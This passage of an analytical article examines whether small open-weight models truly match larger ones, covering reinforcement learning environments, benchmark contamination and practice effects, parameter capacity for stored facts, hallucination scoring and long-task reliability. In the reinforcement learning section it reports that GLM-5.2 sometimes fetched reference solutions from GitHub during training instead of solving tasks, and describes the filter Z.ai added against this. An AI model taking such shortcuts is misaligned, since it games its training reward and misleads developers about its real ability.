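The same caution applies to a tie with another company's model. Qwen3.8 27B tied with GLM-5.2 in August, but if Alibaba distilled it from the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, its teacher was about three times the size of GLM-5.2. The teacher matters a great deal to someone asking whether developers can stop building large models, though not to someone choosing a model to run.

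### Reinforcement learning

Distillation doesn't seem to be the main reason for GLM-5.3's gains. In *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, Nathan Lambert (2026) attributes them to a larger reinforcement learning programme, and points out that a developer can't copy training environments, or the infrastructure to run them, from another model's answers.

An environment is a simulated workspace with a task and a way of scoring the result. In one Z.ai environment, the model had to find out why a machine learning pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as wanting tasks that resemble "real units of expert work" more than coding exercises. Z.ai's staff could not build enough environments by hand, so they used AI agents to make them. A separate grader agent scored each attempt, and Z.ai accepted a grader only if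 it passed a correct solution and failed an attempt that left the task untouched or unfinished.

Such training can reward shortcuts. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai found while training GLM-5.2 that the model sometimes fetched reference solutions from GitHub instead of solving the problem, and did so more often than GLM-5.1. Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls. A second model then checked the flagged calls, and any it judged to be shortcuts returned dummy data.

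The tasks also resemble the coding and command-line tests on which GLM-5.3 gained most. In Z.ai's own tests, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Lambert thinks that the benchmark scores are genuine but that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading proprietary models. Lambert also says that tuning to benchmarks is standard across the industry and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Z.ai has an extra reason to care about its index scores, because they affect its share price.

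### Contamination and practice

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A contaminated model can repeat an answer it would not otherwise have found. Training on the test task means training on the same kind of problem, but not on the test's own items. Contamination is like seeing the exam paper in advance, while training on the test task is like working through fifty similar papers.

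Developers can check for contamination. Google removed test sets from Gemma 3's pre-training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which researchers compared the full instructions of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

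Passing such a check does not rule out the effect of practice. The 1,535 tasks are meant to make models better at working in a terminal, which is the skill Terminal-Bench measures. This training is legitimate, and the improvement is real if users want the same skill. But it confounds any claim about size, because one developer may have given a 27B model far more practice than another gave a 750B model.

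### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed a way to remove the confound, which is to train all the models on the same task material before testing them. They applied it to 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe pre-training on test-like material, and fitted this equation to the scores:

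accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the pre-training computation, c is the level of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

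That result alone could mean that fine-tuning hides real differences, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether practice could create a lead. They gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed this lead too.

#### Practice or leaked questions

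A second experiment suggests that practice mattered more than leaked questions. The usual method for scoring ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they led by a wide margin when the researchers presented the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, with all four options listed. Leaked questions could hardly explain a lead that depended on the format. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

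#### What equal practice does to the effect of size

Differences in practice for a test can affect scores as much as a large difference in model size. Before fine-tuning, the older models had to reach about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to beat random guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they only had to reach about the scale of Pythia 410M, which has a seventeenth of the parameters.

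Equal practice also made scale a better predictor of scores. Among the older models, a linear fit to the logarithm of pre-training computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings and 7.7 in the GSM8K rankings. One model moved 21 places. The three families compared in detail, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, differed greatly before practice but followed almost the same trend afterwards.

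This evidence supports the view that some small models match larger ones because they are better prepared for the tests. It is not direct proof, because the experiment compared old and new models at equal computation, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A statistically insignificant difference also does not show that the models are exactly equal. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and short mathematics problems, and preparation may affect scores differently on the long agent tasks in today's indices.

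#### A version for reasoning models

It is hard to give models equal practice when nobody has suitable training material, and the choice of material can affect scores considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one 1.5B model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

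Their alternative trains the model on the test's own questions but uses the answer to only one of them. The model first trains on that question by reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format. It then answers the remaining questions many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Using a different first question changed the score by less than a point. Scores were nearly the same on questions that the researchers had kept out of training, so the method did not simply fit the model to the questions it trained on.

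Wang and Heckel applied this to the Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results for the 7B models, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal practice on the test format, that lead almost vanished, except for the version distilled from DeepSeek R1, which stayed ahead. Distillation from a strong teacher may therefore add something that such practice does not.

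GLM-5.3 is a rough version of this experiment at full scale, because it is GLM-5.2 with more training on the same base model. That training raised its score by 7 points, so GLM-5.2's one-point lead over Qwen3.8 27B in August understated what its 753 billion parameters could do. A fair test would also give the 27B another round of training, which might raise its score by several points too.

### Private and newly written tests

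The most common defence against contamination is to keep the test secret. In September, Artificial Analysis announced that private material made up 40% of the weight in v4.2, double the share in v4.1. It counted AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, and CritPt, whose solutions are secret. If the CritPt solutions are still secret, the same count gives 55% for v5.0, including FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis describes as private.

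Another defence is to write questions after the developer has finished training. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming competitions. Neither defence stops developers from training a model on the kinds of task in a test. A developer who knows that an index contains command-line tasks can write thousands of similar ones without seeing any from the test.

A new test is often harder than the old one, so a lower score on it is poor evidence of contamination. For example, GLM-5.2 scored much lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on version 2.1, but this could be entirely due to harder tasks. A better check is to compare a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

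Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) compares 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and runs from −100 to 100. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had widely trained on the public questions, models should have scored higher on them.

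The correlation can't rule out a modest advantage for a few models. At 0.991, the scatter around the line is about 13% of the spread between models. If net scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, individual models would typically lie 2.7 points from the line, so a small amount of contamination would not stand out. The check also can't detect practice, which would raise public and private scores equally. It covers only factual questions, so it provides no evidence about the coding and agent tests where Qwen3.8 27B does best.

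#### Whether small models lose more on unseen tests

If developers prepare small models more heavily for known tests, small models should lose more points when the tests change. The move to v5.0 is weak evidence of this, since Qwen3.8 27B lost slightly more points than DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 did. But these are only three models, and the 27B may be worse at hard tasks.

Small models may gain more from practice than larger ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models have a particularly strong bias towards option A in multiple-choice questions, which practice with the format can correct without adding any knowledge.

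A cleaner test could use Artificial Analysis's data to subtract the private score from the public score for each open-weight model among the 86, then check whether the difference grows as the parameter count falls. The same comparison on a coding test would be more informative, since developers can prepare a small model for coding much more easily than for recalling thousands of unrelated facts.

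## Abilities that still depend on size: stored facts and long tasks

Extra training on coding and agent tasks can make up for a small parameter count on those tasks, but the tiny rise in GLM-5.2's factual accuracy suggests that such training adds few facts. Larger models have also done better on long tasks, though the evidence that long tasks require size is weaker.

### Why facts need room

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2^100, which a model that can do arithmetic can calculate without having stored the answer. A model can't calculate a town's founding year that way. If the year must lie between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible answers, and picking one takes about 9 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that a model must store those 9 bits in its parameters,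 however well it reasons.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. They wrote these facts into short biographies with varied wording and trained models from scratch on only those biographies. Because the facts were random, they could calculate the fewest bits a model would need to store to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

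A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so storing one needed 16 bits, and storing all five random facts about a person needed about 47 bits. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no bits because the employer determined the city. After enough training, models of every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each invented person took up roughly 23 parameters, plus a little for the name.

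At 2 bits per parameter, a 27B model can store 54 billion bits of facts, or 6.75 gigabytes, while a 397B model can store about 99 gigabytes. The 27B model's capacity is an eighth of the 54 gigabytes that its weights occupy at 16-bit precision.

Morris and colleagues used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to write down the dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the memorised amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

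By this measure, a 27B model could hold about 12 gigabytes. But Morris and colleagues counted exact sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that appeared in many wordings during training and that the model could use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure is closer to what a user means by knowledge. The 12-gigabyte figure is also a very large extrapolation, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters.

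### Room and repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a 27B model has room for nearly four times as much, which makes it puzzling that such models miss so many facts in Wikipedia.

Part of the explanation is that a model has to be trained on a fact many times to store it efficiently. The table shows how capacity changed in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

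| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths of the training text useless | about 0.05 |
| The same, with a label marking the useful text | about 0.5 |
| 1,000 times, then parameters compressed to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 times, then parameters compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 |

A real model probably stores far less than 2 bits of rare facts per parameter, because much web text teaches no facts and some parameters also have to handle grammar and reasoning. The last row is a reason for caution about running 4-bit copies at home, though it comes from models already at full capacity and from only one compression method.

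Repetition matters for real facts too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models correctly named prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but gave their founding years correctly only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few include the year it opened. Across 78 questions with Wikipedia traffic data, page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly.

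Larger models may need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, as well as having more room to store it. The same paper cites Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that 7B models acquired facts more effectively during training than 1B models. It also cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

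### Knowing an answer and declining to guess

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Intelligence Index, measures how many facts a model can recall and how often it makes up an answer. The first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

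A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three measures follow:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / all questions not answered correctly

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (A − H × (1 − A)). A model can therefore raise its score either by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more of those it would get wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave a wrong answer to just 26% of the rest, for a higher score of about −6.

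Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with parameter count among open-weight models, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Proprietary models can also combine wide knowledge with frequent guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro set a record for accuracy, at 53%, but had a hallucination rate of 88%.

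How often a model guesses seems to depend mainly on how its developer trained it. On the three hardest levels of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89–97% of the questions they didn't get right. For OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5 models, nano and mini, the figure was 3–4%.

#### The April 2026 scores

In April, Artificial Analysis reported net scores of −42 for Qwen3.5-27B, −30 for the 397B version and −10 for GPT-5 at medium effort. It attributed the 27B model's low score to its size. The article doesn't split the net scores into accuracy and hallucination, and the formula shows how much that split matters. The last two columns below are calculated rather than measured.

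| Model | Net score, v1, April 2026 | Accuracy if the hallucination rate is 80% | Hallucination rate if accuracy is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −42 | 21% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −30 | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | −10 | 39% | 47% |

The 12-point gap between the two Qwen models could mean that the larger one knows a third more of the answers, or that both know the same amount and the smaller one guesses more. For GPT-5, the first reading is probably about right, since it matches the accuracy measured at high effort. But GPT-5's size is unknown, so its lead is not evidence about the effect of parameter count.

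These scores can't be compared with current ones because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in late 2026, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy works out at only about 59%, but it had the highest net score, 54, because it guessed on just 11% of the questions it couldn't answer. Accuracy is the better measure for studying the effect of size, but the hallucination rate also matters when choosing a model.

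### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI first published in April 2026, measures accuracy alone on 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them. About 82% of GPT-5's questions were easy, whatever difficulty the prompt specified, so most of the harder ones came from Wikidata (557) and from records of computer science researchers (345). Li wrote or adapted the remaining 97. Filters removed questions whose answers a model could derive by a rule.

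Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakest model that answered a question correctly determines its tier, and questions that no model answered correctly form the seventh tier. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

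The results for two Qwen3.5 models, both with reasoning on, show which facts the smaller one lacks.

| Tier | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 84% | 92% |
| 4 | The research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 49% | 82% |
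| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 17% | 49% |
| 6 | The research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | 8% | 17% |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 8% | 15% |
| Average | | 51.8% | 64.7% |

The two models are nearly equal on common knowledge and far apart on moderately obscure facts. The gap on tier 4 is large partly because Li chose questions for that tier that Qwen3 235B could answer and Qwen3 32B could not, which made it likely to separate a large Qwen model from a small one. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the 27B model's lower net score on AA-Omniscience comes only from guessing more.

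#### The fit to size

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Model size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. The fitted line predicts 47% accuracy for a 27B model and 66% for a 397B one, a gap of 19 points. The actual gap between the Qwen3.5 models of those sizes was 13 points, mostly because the 27B model did better than predicted.

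Within the Qwen3.5 family, factual accuracy follows total parameters exactly, while the Intelligence Index does not.

| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy on the probes | Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 51.8% | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35B | 54.8% | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | 61.3% | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 64.7% | 45 |

The 27B model tied with the 122B on the index but scored almost 10 points lower on facts. It also scored lower on facts than the 35B, despite scoring 5 points higher on the index.

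Other developers' models improved a great deal without learning more facts. Gemma 3 scored 10 on v4.0 of the index and Gemma 4 31B scored 39, but accuracy on the probes rose only from 46.5% for Gemma 3 27B to 47.0%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 7 index points higher than K2.5, which has the same number of parameters, but accuracy on the probes fell from 74.2% to 71.2%.

The fit describes an average, and individual models can be far from it. Qwen3.5-35B scored 54.8%, about the same as the older Qwen3-235B (54.7%), which has nearly seven times as many parameters. When Li used the fit to estimate a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% interval ran from about a third to three times the estimate. It is therefore not unusual for a 27B model to match a 60B model on facts, though matching a 750B model would be.

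#### The test over time

Li's regression suggests that models of a fixed size have gained factual knowledge much more slowly than the densing law implies. Li fitted the regression described earlier, without its developer terms, to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In it, b is the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters and c is the gain per month. Without the date term, b was 0.149. If the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 0.0129 a month. The measured value of c was 0.0013 (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is a gain of 1.6 percentage points a year, compared with about 15 under the densing law.

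The result rules out the densing law's pace for these questions, but doesn't prove there has been no progress. Even at the top of the interval, the size needed for a given accuracy would halve about every 14 months, which is much too slow for a small model to match a large one released in the same quarter.

Li also fitted size and date to scores that developers had published on other benchmarks.

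| Benchmark | Models | Share of variation that size explains | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| The probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. They have improved almost not at all on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li did not write it, but only ten models had published scores.

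#### Criticisms

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two serious faults in the first version. It subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code replaced a tier's negative score with zero, contrary to the description in the text. This helped small models that guessed a lot. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

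Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and accepted that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which doesn't penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

These faults matter less for open-weight models, because their sizes are public. The trend over time also stayed flat, within 0.004 a month of zero, in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. They added a separate constant for each developer and then for each model family, removed the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions, and scored the tiers both ways. They point out, though, that Xiao and colleagues never meant the densing law to cover factual recall, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

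The revised version still has problems. Questions about computer science researchers make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, so the test samples a narrow part of human knowledge. A refusal counts as ignorance even if the model has stored the fact. A single score can also be far from what a model has stored. With the same parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60% without reasoning and 77% with it, although this is an extreme case, since reasoning added an average of 2.3 points across 30 models.

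### Knowledge and reasoning in training experiments

Comparisons of released models can't fully separate the effects of size and training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites one better-controlled result from Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who compared models of different sizes from a single family, BLOOM. Within that family, the logarithm of model size explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts.

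Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether knowledge and reasoning favor different model sizes. They trained models of many sizes, dividing fixed amounts of computation between parameters and training text in different ways. The best division for factual questions had more parameters and less text than the best division for writing code. Part of this difference came from how much factual material and code the training data contained, but some remained after they adjusted for that. The apparent best size could change by almost 50% depending on the text used to measure loss.

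This helps explain why developers can make a 27B model so good at coding. Training it on far more text than the compute-optimal amount works better for coding than for storing facts. This difference is also consistent with the earlier finding that the best small models have improved much more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro.

### Looking facts up

A small model with a search engine can look up obscure facts it hasn't memorised, such as the founding year of Eliot, Maine. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tested this with questions about subjects of varying popularity. Models that could retrieve text did much better than far larger models answering from memory when the subject was little known, but models without retrieval remained competitive on popular subjects.

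The benefit depends on whether the model searches when it needs to. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise have replied "I don't know", and searching finds the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows the results for three hypothetical models.

| Model | Correct from memory | Hallucination rate | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, guesses often | 25% | 80% | 39% |
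| Small, seldom guesses | 25% | 26% | 75% |
| Large, guesses often | 40% | 80% | 51% |

The small model that seldom guesses does best by a wide margin, although it knows less than the large one. For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit work with external tools. Software that forces a search for every question would remove most of the difference between the three models, but it would be slower and more expensive.

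A model also needs stored knowledge to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that hasn't learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Jackson and colleagues add that a model with more stored knowledge can use slow and expensive tools less often.

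A missing fact is a harder problem when the task gives no sign that the fact is needed. A programmer who knows that a library function has a security flaw will avoid the function without being asked, but a model that doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to search for it. Factual benchmarks don't measure this problem because each question makes clear which fact is needed.

A small model with weak recall can still do well at tasks that use tools. In April, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46, even though GPT-5 led by 32 points on facts. This suggests that many agent tasks supply the information the model needs or let the model find it.

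### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s) / ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
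| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

On a test of single steps, the first and last models would differ by less than one percentage point, a gap that few benchmarks could detect. Yet the last model can handle tasks ten times as long. Current agents do take this many steps. Qwen3.8 Max averaged 64 per task on the earlier office-work test, and if each step were 99% reliable, it would complete 53% of 64-step tasks without a mistake.

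*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested whether larger models are better at carrying out long tasks that require neither knowledge nor planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it was given some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn.

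The simple formula didn't fully describe the results because mistakes were not independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, and their own earlier errors in the text made further errors more likely. Increasing model size did not fix this, but letting the model reason before answering largely did. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. A small reasoning model may therefore avoid some of the disadvantage that Sinha and colleagues found when models answered directly.

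Real tasks also differ from the experiment because an agent can often notice and correct a mistake. A coding agent that breaks a program can run the tests, read the error message and try again. The chance of recovering from a mistake then matters as much as the chance of making one, and developers can train models to recover.

The best evidence from 2026 on this point comes from the Qwen models compared earlier. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% and Qwen3.5-397B scored 52.5%. A small difference in reliability per step could produce this 11-point gap. If every task took 100 steps and allowed no mistakes, the scores would correspond to a reliability of 99.13% and 99.36% per step. The real tasks vary in length and allow corrections, so these figures are only illustrative. The two models were almost level on SWE-bench Verified, so the advantage of size varies a lot even among agent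 tasks.

Under the same assumptions, the later Qwen3.6-27B had a per-step success rate of 99.48%, higher than the larger model's, though part of the gain may have come from training on similar tasks. Its score on SimpleVQA's factual questions barely rose from the previous generation.
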